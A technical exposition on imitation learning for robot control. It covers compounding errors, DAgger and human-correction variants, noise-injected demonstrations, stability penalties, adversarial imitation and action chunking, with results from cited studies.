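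At the start of a demonstration, the arm stays still until the person begins to move it. If that takes one second at 30 frames a second, there are 30 nearly identical images, and in 29 of them the recorded action is to stay still. A policy that stays still is therefore almost always right on these frames. In a rollout, staying still leaves the image unchanged, so the policy stays still again. This is latching, even though the policy doesn't receive its previous action as an input. The resting arm is a familiar state, but no demonstration shows it resting for thirty seconds.

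Cowling removed the idle frames from the training data and trained Diffusion Policy again. Successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The validation error looked slightly worse, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because Cowling also removed the idle frames from the held-out recordings. The rollouts took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. This environment shift may have contributed to the failures, but it can't explain the improvement, since both versions ran in the same light. The study is a company preprint about one task on one robot arm, so the exact success rates may not carry over to other robots.

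### When the error does predict success

Once SmolVLA's arm started moving, its validation error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors, at 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts in which the arm moved. Over all rollouts, their success rates were 38% and 73%. The validation error was a fair guide to how well the policies handled the ball, but it didn't predict whether the arm would start moving.

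Even during the task, some errors matter far more than others. A gripper can carry a bottle along many paths, but it has to close in the right place. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual squared error with one that covers only critical moments such as grasping and insertion, which an AI model picked out from video. The method also applies the smoothing that the robot uses in operation and allows for small differences in timing, so its results don't depend only on the choice of moments.

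They tested 27 policies on a simulated benchmark with 49 tasks. The usual error had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success, and the critical error −0.87. The results depended strongly on how the policies differed:

| What varied between the policies | Number of policies | Usual error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
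| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Method of fine-tuning | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Underlying vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Each group has so few policies that a small change in their order can shift these values considerably. The usual error put the five policies trained for different numbers of steps in the correct order, but it put the policies trained on different amounts of data in almost exactly the wrong order. The correct ranking doesn't contradict the swings that Block and colleagues found between consecutive updates, since the five policies were 20,000 training steps apart and probably differed much more than policies one update apart.

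Cowling found the opposite when varying the amount of data. As demonstrations were added on the ball task, the error fell steadily and success rose. Huang and colleagues attribute their reversed ranking to movements that take up much of a recording but have little effect on the outcome. Whether the usual error can rank policies therefore depends on both the task and how the policies differ. Choosing among the three types of model by the usual error would have given a success rate 25.8 percentage points below the best available.

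## What changes when the expert labels the learner's own states?

A careful driver's recordings lack views from the edge of the lane. One way to get them is to let the network drive there and ask the driver what to do. Ross and colleagues built the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm on this idea. Training is still ordinary supervised learning, but most of the training states now come from the learner's own runs.

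### The loop

The expert first demonstrates the task, and we train a policy on the recordings as in behavior cloning. We then repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert which action to take in each of these states.
3. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

After a fixed number of rounds, we keep the policy that agrees best with the expert on its own states.

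Suppose in the second round the network lets the car drift toward the left edge. The driver turns a wheel to the right, but the wheel is connected only to the recorder, so the car keeps drifting. Every frame of the drift now has a correct steering angle, and the next network can learn from these frames. If that network makes mistakes in other situations, the driver labels those frames in the third round. Each new network also trains on the older data, so it still learns to drive in the middle of the lane.

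DAgger has an optional mixing parameter, β. At every decision in round i, the car takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise, and the expert labels the state either way. In the first round β is usually 1, so that round is an ordinary demonstration. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for instance by half each round. Shrinking it gradually helps when the first policies are so poor that they would fill the dataset with states a better policy never reaches.

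Even a little help from the expert can change where a run goes. If the expert makes 1% of the decisions (β = 0.01), it acts about 30 times in a drive of 3,000 decisions, and any of those actions may rescue the car. In DAgger's proof, a run can therefore be treated as representative of the learner only once β is below 1/T, where T is the number of decisions in the run. For drives of this length, if β halves each round, it falls below that threshold in the 13th round.

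Ross and Bagnell proposed two forerunners in 2010. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies produce. A five-minute drive would need 3,000 policies, and training could not stop before the last one. SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert in full control. Each round adds a newly trained policy to a random mixture and reduces the expert's share. The final controller still chooses at random among all these policies, including the poor early ones, which can make it unstable.

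### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger's guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, which studies a repeated game. In each round, a player commits to a choice and then learns the loss for that choice. The player's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. With a *no-regret* algorithm, regret shrinks to zero over many rounds, even if an adversary picks the losses.

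In DAgger, the choice in round i is a policy $\hat\pi_i$, and the loss $\ell_i$ is the average disagreement with the expert over the states that this same policy visits. Training on all the earlier data means choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds. This strategy has no regret if the training penalty is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward like a bowl around a single best setting of the parameters. Without mixing, it follows that

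$$\min_i\ \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

Here N is the number of rounds, $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in Π over all the collected states, and $\gamma_N$ is the regret. The first inequality holds because the best policy in the sequence has a loss no higher than the sequence's average. The best policy's loss is an error rate on the learner's own states, as the uTε bound requires. Ross and colleagues conclude that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

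The penalty for a neural network is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not strictly cover most current robot policies. It also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, it requires a number of rounds that grows with u²T², far more than anyone uses in practice.

The guarantee is also useful only when $\varepsilon_N$ is small, which requires a single policy that can match the expert in nearly all the states the earlier policies visited. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where this condition fails. A simulated robot is four times as heavy in one region as in the rest of the plane, and the learned policy is a single linear rule. The demonstrations never enter the heavy region, and cloning reaches the expert's performance. DAgger's policies do enter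 it, and the rule then has to compromise between regions that need different corrections.

Zero regret doesn't rule out a bad policy either. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a task we can picture as driving on a road with three forks. The learner must either always turn left or always turn right. At the first fork, the expert turns left onto a paved road and keeps left after that. A car that ends up on the dirt road to the right should keep right. One time in four, the car slips onto the dirt road despite turning left.

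Always turning left is the better policy, averaging 0.5 disagreements with the expert per drive, while always turning right averages 1. But if DAgger starts with "always right", the expert labels every drive left, right, right. Most of the labels are "right", so retraining never changes the policy. DAgger still has no regret, because "always right" is the best policy for the states on the dirt road. DAgger gets stuck this way 25% of the time with one initial demonstration and 1.6% of the time with five. Cloning on enough demonstrations always finds the better policy, and so would DAgger with a learner that could tell the roads apart.

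DAgger also gives every disagreement the same weight, however much damage it does. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car beside a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, no action helps, so the expert might as well steer straight. The learner can easily imitate that, so a policy that drives off the cliff at once can have a low error rate.

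AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) uses costs instead. The learner drives until a random moment, the car tries some action, and the expert drives the rest of the way. The next policy learns to choose actions that leave the expert with a low remaining cost. This can mislead a learner much less capable than the expert. If the expert can handle a short, narrow road between two cliffs, the learner will choose that road because the expert's cost there is low, even if the learner could only have managed the longer, safer one.

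### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A linear rule steered the kart from a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and a person supplied the correct steering. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 decisions. Training the cloned policy on more of the expert's laps did not reduce its falls, because those laps were all similar and showed no recoveries. SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

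In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner used four linear classifiers, one for each button, and received data from 5,000 decisions in each of 20 rounds. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so recordings of its play didn't show what to do right next to one. A learner trained on these recordings often walked Mario up to an obstacle and stayed there, and adding more recordings did not help.

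The randomly generated stages were about 4,250 units long on average. DAgger's policy covered 2,980 units per stage with no mixing after the first round and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without mixing, Mario often got stuck in the early rounds and produced many near-identical frames, while occasional help from the planner got him free to reach more varied states.

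The third test was handwriting recognition, on about 6,600 words. A linear classifier predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own prediction for the previous one. Accuracy was 82% when each letter was predicted separately, 83.6% when the classifier was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger needed no new labels here, because the correct letter is the same whatever the classifier predicted before it. The gain is modest, probably because a wrong prediction affects only a small part of the next input.

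All these learners were linear, so they probably could not have matched their experts everywhere even with unlimited data. Laskey and colleagues tested how much this matters on 100 random grid worlds, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a linear classifier, but the two methods improved at the same rate when the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' finding that interaction brings no general advantage when the policy class contains the expert.

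### When a person has to supply the labels

Labeling thousands of states is harder for people than for a planning program, which doesn't get tired or confused. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees using one camera. From the second round on, the drone recorded the pilot's joystick commands but did not follow them. Unable to see the effects of these commands, the pilot tended to turn too sharply, and the drone could learn to do the same. The pilot also reacted late when the drone suddenly veered toward a tree.

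The researchers added a line to the video that showed roughly where each command would take the drone, and let the pilot label the flight afterwards with the video slowed to a third of its speed. The pilot could also take over or force a landing to prevent a crash. These interventions kept the most dangerous states out of the data, but the researchers argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

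After three rounds and about a kilometer of training flights, the drone flew an average of 50 meters between failures in a park with scattered trees. In denser forest it flew about 40 meters, compared with 80 for the pilot. In the park, 29% of the failures involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow field of view. Typically the drone swerved around one tree, turned again to avoid another and hit the first with its side. The policy had no memory of what it had just passed, so more labels could not have fixed this problem.

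Laskey and colleagues tested how hard labeling is by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own runs on half-speed video. Policies trained on the extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained on the labeled runs about 40%.

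Five of the students also tried to reproduce their own demonstrations through the labeling interface. The correlation between their labels and their original movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm. The labels were therefore unreliable, but the robot's runs also included awkward positions that required more complicated movements. The study doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

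Letting the expert act some of the time may not help either. If the steering wheel works only intermittently, the car seems to respond with a delay, and people tend to overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, suspect that this made the labels worse in their own driving experiment, where DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds.

### Taking the wheel

In Kelly and colleagues' alternative, Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the learner drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the person's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data. The takeovers also make training safer, but Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot recognize danger and react quickly.

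Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a road with parked cars, starting from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and adding up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider the real-car data too limited for firm conclusions.

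Takeovers produce different data from DAgger. In DAgger, every state comes from the learner's run, and the expert labels them all, even those where the learner did well. In a takeover, the learner's driving produces only the first state, and the later ones lie on the person's route back to safety. The stretches where nobody intervened get no labels. DAgger's guarantee concerns the average error over all the states the learner visits, so it does not directly apply to takeovers. The advantages of takeovers are that the person feels how the car responds and that the data include complete, successful recoveries.

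*RePO-VLA* (2026) therefore calls such data "DAgger-style" and warns against treating the actions that led to a failure as expert actions. *DreamVLA* (2026) describes a version for simulated humanoid robots. An expert policy starts from states in the learner's failed runs, and training uses only the segments in which the expert succeeds. This should also filter out states from which the expert cannot recover.

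### Corrections on recent robots

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with extra demonstrations on eight tasks. They gave each base policy either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with HG-DAgger corrections, collected in four rounds of 25 with retraining after each. The table shows how often the robot completed the whole task without help.

| Task | Base policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
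|---|---|---|---|
| Moving strawberries (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Packing books into a box | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
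| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Training on corrections worked better than training on more demonstrations in every task, even though only the parts of those runs where the expert took over entered the training data. On the fridge task, the robot succeeded less often after training on more demonstrations. Extra expert laps had also failed to help in Super Tux Kart. Each real-world figure comes from only 25 attempts, so a measured 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 99%, but the advantage over demonstrations is large and consistent.

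Ai and colleagues used the simulated tasks to test which parts of the procedure mattered. When they collected all 100 corrected runs from the original base policy, the success rate was 89.2% on the strawberry task and 80.0% on the fridge task, so retraining between rounds added 3.6 and 10 percentage points. Training on the learner's own actions as well as the corrections did little harm on the fridge task (88.0%) but reduced success on the strawberry task to 10.8%, which supports the warning in *RePO-VLA*.

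Other results are consistent with this. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) let people correct a robot's arm and many-jointed hand together, and report success rates 25% higher on average than with training on fixed recordings alone. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached 100% success on three real tasks within 101 minutes of training on the robot. They combined human corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the robot also learns from its own successes and failures, so corrections alone may not explain the result. In robot navigation, *GN0* (2026) includes a DAgger stage with 284,000 samples from closed-loop runs, followed by reinforcement learning.

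Researchers disagree about what a person should do after taking over. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask the operator to move the robot back to a familiar state and then complete the current step, after which the episode ends. They argue that backing up is easier to learn than finishing a delicate step from an unfamiliar position. Backing up also gives the robot another try. If each attempt succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

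Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes. Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes they studied in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. On tasks such as hanging a shirt and sealing a container, they report that their method outperformed the previous best while using a tenth of the data and collection time. It depends on being able to undo mistakes, so it would not help a robot that has broken a glass.

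Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* that the operator intervene before the robot makes an error. They found that corrections made after an error can teach a robot to perform recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Their system, PHIL, uses a headset to show the operator the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, and the operator takes over if the plan looks wrong. They then train the policy to prefer the operator's movement to the plan it replaced.

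With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL averaged 70.3% success with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, and 76.9% with another, compared with 57.8%. Early corrections also made unnecessary recoveries about a tenth as common. The higher success rates may come partly from PHIL's new training objective, since HG-DAgger does not use the rejected plans. Early takeovers also leave fewer examples of how to recover from a real mistake, and the robot will still need those examples if it makes a mistake when nobody is supervising it.

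All these methods need a person's attention for longer than the corrections last. In the study by Ai and colleagues, the time operators spent in control per episode fell by 72% between the first round and the fourth. They still had to watch every run from start to finish, and the study did not measure that time.

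## What can be done without asking the expert again?

Often nobody is available to watch the learner and correct it. The demonstrator may have left, or a company may own only old recordings. If the demonstrations have not been recorded yet, engineers can arrange for them to include recoveries from errors. Otherwise, they can change how they train the learner, let it practice in a simulator, or change how often it observes its surroundings.

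### Disturbing the expert

Pomerleau shifted camera images because he did not want the driver to swerve on purpose. Engineers can also push the car off course while the driver steers. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands during demonstrations. For example, if the driver holds the wheel straight and the system turns it two degrees to the left, the car drifts and the driver steers back. The recorder stores the off-center view with the driver's correction, without the added noise.

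The noise should resemble the learner's mistakes, so that the disturbed expert visits the states the learner will visit. Since nobody knows those mistakes in advance, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) works in rounds. The expert gives some demonstrations, engineers train a policy on them, and the policy's errors determine the noise for the next batch. For Gaussian noise, the covariance is

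$$\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

When the network outputs only a steering command, Σ is its average squared error, so if it is typically off by two degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of two degrees. With several commands, the formula adds the most noise to the ones the network predicts least accurately. Engineers can then scale the noise up, because the network will make larger errors when it acts on its own than it does on the expert's states.

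If the penalty for each decision is between 0 and 1, Laskey and colleagues show that the learner's total penalty on its own states differs from its total on the disturbed expert's states by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{learner}}\,\|\,p_{\text{disturbed expert}}\big)},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions of episodes differ. A deterministic expert without noise never does what an erring learner does, so the divergence is infinite. Noise can make it finite, but the bound is loose. Suppose the learner's actions carry the same noise as the expert's and are also off by a tenth of its standard deviation at each of 100 decisions. The divergence is then 0.5, and the bound allows a difference of 50 out of a possible 100.

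DART matched DAgger in experiments on four simulated walking and running tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Four people also taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations without noise succeeded 49% of the time. When 30 of the 40 included noise, success rose to 79%. When the noise simulated twice as much error, success was 72%, perhaps because the demonstrators found the stronger noise harder to handle.

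DART's analysis assumes that the noise does not change how the expert chooses actions, which may be false for people. The expert must also be able to undo each disturbance. A driver on a wide, empty road can recover from noise in the steering, and the corrections are useful, but noise in a gripper carrying a glass will usually break the glass, which the expert cannot undo.

### Why simple noise can be enough

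Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of demonstrations can be enough when half the recordings contain noise of the same size in every direction and the other half contain none. The machines with identical recordings show why the noise helps. In the undisturbed demonstrations x was always 0, so nobody could tell whether the right correction was −1.2x or +0.95x. If a disturbance moves x to 0.01, the part of the expert's next command that corrects x is −0.012 in Machine 1 and +0.0095 in Machine 2, so one disturbed step is enough to tell which correction to learn.

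In general, let δ be the small deviation that noise n causes from the undisturbed path. To a first approximation,

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_t\,n_t ,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, and $K_t$ is the expert's correction for a small deviation. The learner's action errors also enter through $B_t$. Noise therefore produces the largest deviations in the directions where the learner's errors can grow most, and the recordings show the most corrections there. Directions that noise barely affects need less data, because the learner's errors barely accumulate in them either.

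Leaving out constants, the guarantee is

$$\text{trajectory error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{training error on the mixed recordings}.$$

The trajectory error is the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, capped at each step and summed over the episode, and σ is the size of the noise. As with varied demonstrations in general, a factor of T replaces the exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable and both the system and the policies respond smoothly to small changes. A collision or a sudden loss of grip breaks this smoothness.

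The undisturbed half of the recordings matters because noise can shift the average path, so a set of only noisy recordings may not include the undisturbed path. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where one clean recording would identify the expert's policy, but a learner with only noisy recordings is very likely to keep an error proportional to σ⁴. Recording the expert's intended action is also important, because training on the noisy commands instead ruined performance on the simulated runner HalfCheetah.

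In the DART experiments by Laskey and colleagues, noise of equal size in every direction did poorly and led to unsafe policies. In a humanoid test by Zhang and colleagues, however, simple noise was more reliable than DART or DAgger. The amount of noise may explain the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every command, while Zhang and colleagues describe disturbances of about 0.4 as sizable for HalfCheetah, whose commands range from −1 to 1.

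### Training the learner to return

Engineers can still train a policy to steer back toward the demonstrated states after the recordings have been made. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a second penalty to behavior cloning that discourages the learner from moving away from those states.

Suppose the command u sets a car's sideways speed. Close to a recorded position, the policy changes its command by k for each meter of displacement. The displacement e then follows

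$$\dot e = k\,e ,$$

where $\dot e$ is its rate of change. With k = −0.5 per second, the displacement shrinks. With k = +0.1, it grows. Both policies can fit a recording from the middle of the lane equally well, but the stability penalty is zero for the first and positive for the second. Training can therefore favor the correction without having seen the driver make one.

For a system with several variables, a matrix M replaces k, and deviations die away locally if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The method minimizes

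$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\Big[\|a-\pi(s)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\operatorname{Re}\,\sigma_i(M_s)\big)\Big],$$

where 𝒟 is the set of recordings, $\sigma_i(M_s)$ are the eigenvalues at the recorded state s, and λ sets the weight of the stability penalty. Calculating M requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. If that model is exact, the exponential lower bound no longer applies.

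Robots seldom have a model of everything around them. Mehta and colleagues use air hockey as a test, where the robot has a model of how its paddle moves but not of how the puck will bounce. In this case, they penalize instability in the paddle's motion alone and also penalize how strongly that motion depends on the puck. If the second penalty were too strong, the paddle would move steadily but not respond to the puck, so the imitation term has to keep it responsive.

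The guarantee is also weaker here. It assumes that the puck's motion stays within a fixed distance of the demonstrated motion, and Mehta and colleagues' limit on the paddle's deviation still grows exponentially with time. Part of this growth arises because the derivation ends up using only the size of the matrix and not the negative sign of its eigenvalues.

Stability can also conflict with finishing the task, since a robot that comes to rest at a demonstrated position is stable but useless. The calculation holds only for small deviations. It also checks each recorded state separately, and a system can still diverge while moving through states that are each stable. Mehta and colleagues report better performance than existing methods in simulations and on a real air-hockey robot, so the penalty can help in practice despite these limitations.

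### Old demonstrations, new practice

A simulator can show which states the learner reaches, even if it can't show what the expert would do there. Spencer and colleagues use this in a family of methods called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). One version runs the learner in the simulator, estimates the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's for each state, and weights the recorded examples by that ratio. If the weights are accurate, the weighted average error on the expert's states equals the average error on the learner's states, as in the derivation of the density-ratio bound.

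The weighting matters when the network cannot be accurate everywhere. In the invented lane example, suppose the network could be wrong in 3% of views from the middle and 10% of views from the edge, instead of 1% and 50%. Cloning selects the original network, which has an error rate of 1.05% against 3.01% for the alternative, because the driver was hardly ever at the edge. For a learner that spends 20% of its time there, the original's error rate is 10.8% and the alternative's is 4.4%, so the weighted penalty selects the alternative. The new network will probably visit the edge less often, so the weights need updating after each round of training.

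However, weighting makes training depend heavily on a few examples. A five-minute recording contains about three edge views, each with a weight of 200, and together they make up a fifth of the total penalty. The effective number of examples, commonly measured as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where w is the weight of each example, is about 74 out of 3,000 recorded frames. If one of the three views has a bad label, the learner may copy that mistake whenever it reaches the edge. Weighting also can't help if the recording contains no edge views.

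*Adversarial imitation* can work without edge views, because the learner has to resemble the expert over whole episodes. In the best-known version, GAIL, a second network called the discriminator tries to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner tries to make this impossible:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^*}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

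where D(s, a) is the probability the discriminator gives to a pair coming from the expert. The learner improves by reinforcement learning, with a reward for pairs that look like the expert's.

Suppose the car drifts to the left edge in the simulator. The discriminator classifies the view as unlike the expert's, so the reward is low. If the learner happens to steer right, the car returns to the middle and the reward rises. The learner can discover a correction that appears in no recording, because the simulator shows where each action leads.

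Matching whole episodes also gives a simpler bound. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner's and the expert's distributions give to any set of state-action pairs. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le T\delta .$$

There is no second factor of T, because δ already includes the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves a similar result for GAIL, in which the loss grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

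The hard part is making δ small. If learning to drive took as many five-minute episodes as GAIL needed on Hopper, the learner would practice for about 125 hours and do a lot of bad driving, so the practice normally has to happen in a simulator. The learner may then rely on the simulator's faults, such as tires that never slip. Matching the expert is also the wrong goal after some mistakes. A robot that has dropped a glass can't return to any demonstrated state, and the closest match to the expert's behavior may be to continue toward the table with an empty gripper.

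### Looking less often

*Action chunking*, in which the robot executes several predicted actions before observing again, is a way to reduce errors that needs neither a simulator nor new demonstrations. Most recent robot policies use it, and engineers usually find that executing a moderate number of actions at a time works better than executing one. This seems surprising, because the robot observes its surroundings less often. For example, a car that takes ten actions a second, in chunks of ten, observes the road once a second, and at 36 kilometers an hour it travels ten meters between observations.

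Zhang and colleagues explain this through stability. If a system is stable in open loop, a badly trained policy may enlarge deviations that would have died away on their own. Suppose each look at a displaced state leads to a reaction that triples the displacement, which then shrinks by 10% per step until the next look. With a chunk of k steps, the displacement changes by a factor of

$$3\times 0.9^{k}.$$

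The factor is 2.7 for single actions, 1.05 for chunks of 10, and 0.36 for chunks of 20. It first drops below 1 at chunks of 11. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same form. If the chunk is longer than a threshold, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the training error, however long the episode. The threshold depends on how fast deviations shrink and, only logarithmically, on how strongly the policy reacts.

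The theorem also requires the predicted actions to keep some model of the system stable, even if that model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume this and don't show that ordinary training ensures it. They show that predicting a chunk is not enough if the robot executes only the first action in the chunk. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback, executing chunks ruined performance.

Their main evidence from robot manipulation comes from Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The learner had full information about the state, and executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved its success rate. In August 2026, two groups proposed different explanations for chunking, and this result is central to their dispute.

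### Old observations and ensembles

A chunked policy makes fewer decisions and bases most of its actions on old observations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of using old observations with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier.

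The policies were trained on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four tasks from the robomimic benchmark. The table shows success rates for the best chunk length or delay.

| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Delayed | Random delay | Several networks with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
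| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking, so the benefit there cannot come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that old observations help because the learner has had less time to drift when it makes them. If the policy predicts the expert's actions well over k steps, they prove that its loss is at most about

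$$(k+1)^{T/k}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε here is the average size of the action errors. The result applies to chunked and delayed policies alike, in systems where an error in the state or action causes an error of at most the same size in the next state. For T = 100, the factor is about 26 billion with k = 10 and 2,601 with k = 50. A policy that reacts to the current state can have a factor on the order of 2¹⁰⁰.

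A single delay did not account for all of chunking's advantage on the robomimic tasks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an *ensemble effect*. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on, so it contains several predictors whose errors partly differ. To test this, they chose a delay at random at every step, which used all the predictors without executing a chunk. Success on Tool Hang rose from 51.6% to 71.8%, close to the 75.2% with chunks. Combining separately trained networks helped even more. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or exceeded chunking.

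These results come from robots that act 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies matched chunking only when they executed five actions at a time. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that people revise their movements less often than 50 to 60 times a second, and that neighboring actions in the recordings therefore belong to the same movement.

### What the demonstrator remembers

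*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the expert's memory. A person opening a drawer may pause for a second to check their grip. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the last two frames can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end. Such an expert is *non-Markovian*, meaning that their actions depend on earlier events as well as the current observation.

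If a pause lasts ten steps, a policy that reproduced the recorded frequencies would have about a 10% chance of starting to move at each step, and only a 0.5% chance of still waiting after 50 steps. But real policies often favor one action too strongly and get stuck, as Cowling's robot arm did in its resting position. Executing a long chunk of actions carries the robot through the pause before the policy can choose to wait again.

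To isolate the effect of the demonstrator's memory, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that assembled a table leg in a simulator, reacting only to what the learner could also see. A second version added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements. Policies trained on the first version did best when they executed one action at a time. With the second version or a human demonstrator, executing moderately long chunks of actions worked best. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human and memoryless demonstrators.

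They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the results only slightly toward shorter chunks. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, also caused a slight shift toward shorter chunks for the memoryless expert, but none for the expert with memory. The corrections for the expert with memory, however, contained the same kinds of pauses, so a two-frame policy could not learn from them when to stop waiting. Adding noise during the demonstrations sometimes raised success rates but caused no clear shift.

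Giving the policy a longer history had a much larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions per chunk was six when the policy saw two frames, and one or two when it saw 16 or 20. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-history policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%. Each policy had 500 test runs, so that difference could be due to chance.

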